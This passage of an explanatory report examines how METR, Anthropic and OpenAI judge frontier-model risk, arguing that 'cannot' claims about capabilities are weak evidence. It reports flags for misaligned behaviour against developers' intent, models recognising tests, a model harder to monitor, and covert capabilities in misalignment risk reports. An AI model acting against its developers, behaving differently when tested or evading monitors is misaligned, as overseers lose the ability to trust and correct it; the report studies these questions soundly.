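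METR (2026) was likewise more confident about what Mythos 5.2 could do than about what it could not do. It judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, based largely on a contest to train a small language model quickly and on information from Anthropic. It thought full automation of AI research and development was unlikely, but described itself as uncertain.

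A poor result in a human trial may also come from the people or the tools rather than the model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's results from a trial in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on difficult scientific scenarios. In one scenario, on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants thought the task would have been impossible within 16 hours without the model. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But the teams had serious operational problems, which Anthropic attributes partly to the software around the model, so the low scores are weaker evidence of inability than they would be without those problems.

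Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher biological risk threshold, but objects that it is unclear what score would have reached it. Unless a developer sets a cutoff score in advance, it can interpret almost any modest improvement as falling short.

OpenAI's documents for GPT-6 Astra focus more on the model's tendencies in realistic use. In a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's internal coding work, Astra received roughly half as many flags as GPT-5.6 Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour (acting against what its developers or users intend). The strength of this evidence depends on the number of flags as well as the number of tasks. If both models were flagged at the same underlying rate, a split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 would occur about 1% of the time, but one at least as uneven as 4 to 2 would occur 69% of the time.

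OpenAI acknowledges in its system card that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, limits what the results show about behaviour outside the test. More samples would not correct for this, because every sample would come from the same recognisable test. OpenAI also reports in the card that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol.

### When a safety judgement depends on limited capabilities

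Evidence that a model's capabilities are limited can also be the main support for a claim that its risk is low. In mid-2026, Anthropic assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as low. METR reviewed that assessment in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They considered Anthropic's report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

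An invented calculation shows what depends on the capability estimate. Write the probability of a catastrophe as

P(model is capable) × P(it tries, if capable) × P(safeguards fail, if it tries)

If the last two probabilities are 0.1 and 0.5, a 2% chance that the model is capable gives a total risk of 0.1%. If the chance is really 20% because poor elicitation hid the skill, the risk is 1%. Strong evidence about the model's intentions or the safeguards could compensate for a mistake about its capabilities, but Jurkovic and colleagues did not find that evidence strong enough.

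Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a similar structure. The first of its eight main claims about misalignment is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic acknowledges, among other limitations, that those capabilities may be stronger than it believes, that relevant capabilities could change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks. Each of these could make a "cannot" claim false without changing any test score. The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it did not independently estimate what the models could do. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but made no redactions.

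Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were already saturated by the time of its February 2026 risk report. Anthropic therefore judged the models' capabilities mainly by surveying 16 staff members. Experienced users may notice weaknesses that a benchmark misses, but they can report only on how the model behaves with their own prompts and tools.

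The same problem affected the August report. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blogger's summary, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence because its best task-based tests were saturated.

METR later examined this part of the August report with access to extensive internal data. It agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both judgements can be correct, because a model can be capable enough to require closer attention but not to cause a catastrophe.

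Outsiders can check only part of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it described which important evidence was missing. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.
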